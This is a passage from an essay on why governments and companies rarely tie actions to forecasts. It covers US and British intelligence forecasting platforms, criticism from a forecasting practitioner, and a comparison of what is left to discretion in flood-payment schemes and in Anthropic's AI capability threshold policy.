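Water level is also much easier to measure than an AI model's abilities. Forecasters can compare their predictions with the gauge after every flood and correct their methods. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. No instrument measures that, and a company that crosses the threshold only once may have few chances to learn from its mistakes.

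Having independent testers do the measurement instead of the company would remove one conflict of interest. But it would not settle who pays, and the testers would face the same ambiguous results.

### Forecasting platforms inside government

The American and British governments have built forecasting platforms without tying any action to the forecasts. In 2010 American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded contracts on events such as a North Korean nuclear test. If a contract that pays 1 when the event happens trades at 0.60, the price implies a probability of about 60%. The agencies used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

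The market's 4,300 participants made about 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that one official estimated only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council took over the market, then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency was meant to develop new methods rather than run them permanently, and funding ended in 2020.

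The same research agency held a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, identified superforecasters and gave their answers more weight. The competition's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but none of the 25 officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use them in a finished report.

The interviews suggest why. Sixty per cent of the officials described problems with incentives or responsibility, 56% mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% said people did not know how well the forecasts worked. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% a lack of transparency. One official thought most major foreign policy choices did not depend on whether the chance of an event was 20% or 40%. The official could reasonably ignore that difference if the threshold for acting were below 20% or above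 40%, but would have to know the threshold to tell.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because Samotin and colleagues found many of the officials through earlier forecasting projects. They also asked how to make new projects permanent and interpreted the answers as explanations of why the old ones had failed.

Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) reports that within about a year the platform had collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people, many of them in 41 government departments. In October 2020, forecasts on Mozambique suggested a higher risk of jihadist activity than officials had thought. Analysts then looked more closely, and the forecasters proved right. This is the best example of influence from either government's platform. The forecasts changed what analysts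 studied, but The Economist does not report a change in spending or policy.

In June 2022 Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited Cosmic Bazaar's success as evidence that a new American pilot could work. By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters and was comparing results with INFER (2023), an American programme. The British government later closed Cosmic Bazaar. Attracting many users evidently does not ensure that decision-makers will pay to keep a platform.

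### The Swift Centre director's criticism

In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former Treasury adviser, blames forecasters for much of this, arguing that they give precise answers to questions officials have not asked. Senior officials often do not know which risks deserve attention and want help choosing the questions. Even a useful probability may never reach a minister, because officials first remove technical material from the advice.

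He thinks forecasts are most useful for revealing disagreement. Two people at a meeting may both call an event "likely" without realising that their probabilities differ by 40 percentage points. Discovering the gap can improve a policy even if the final document contains no forecast. He also complains that funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research while he struggled to pay for training that British officials wanted.

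The director also writes that organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, have neglected it in their own decisions and grants. If he is right, scepticism or ignorance among politicians cannot fully explain why forecasts go unused. One reader replied that an animal welfare fund in the movement forecasts the outcomes of its grants, but neither the reader nor the director shows how common this practice is. The director's organisation would benefit if funders moved money from research to practical work, and he acknowledges that he may sound resentful.

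A former commercial forecaster who replied to the essay largely agreed. In his experience, good clients learn most by questioning the forecaster's assumptions, while other clients lose interest if an honest forecast has a very wide range. He also said some organisations commission large forecasts to protect a conclusion they have already reached, which is symbolic use. Interviews by Samotin and colleagues support the critics only partly, since nearly half of the interviewees thought knowing more about the forecasts' accuracy would help.

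Some projects have tried to start from the decisions officials have to make. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes a project whose organisers met officials several times to find out what they needed. About 100 forecasters then spent three weeks on each set of questions, and the organisers helped officials use the answers. The Swift Centre held a competition to turn forecasts about AI into four-page policy papers. In *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, the organiser describes the intended reader as an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Both designs address the complaint that forecasting questions are irrelevant, but neither commits officials to act on the forecasts.

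### What each arrangement leaves to discretion

| Arrangement | Fixed in advance | Left to discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Flood payments | The forecast level, the action and the source of money | Which eligible households to pay, and how |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Some abilities and safeguards, and an implied pause | Whether a model had crossed a threshold, and whether to revise the policy |
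| Anthropic's policy since then | Existing safeguards and regular reports | Whether to pause, except in limited cases that Anthropic judges itself |
| Government forecasting platforms | The questions and how to score the answers | Whether anyone reads the forecasts or acts on them |

Discretion did the least harm in Bangladesh, where the forecast determined whether payments were made and officials then decided how to make them. Forecasters on the government platforms followed strict rules to produce a forecast, but nobody was required to do anything with it.

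Removing discretion can also cause over-reaction, as when a pre-agreed rule on volcanic ash grounded European flights in 2010. Fixed triggers are safer for cheap or reversible actions, such as phoning flood-prone households, than for actions that could shut down an industry.

A weaker rule would require a response to the forecast but leave the decision open. Sixty per cent of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others feared this would become a box-ticking exercise, and the British government's replies to its climate advisers suggest it could.
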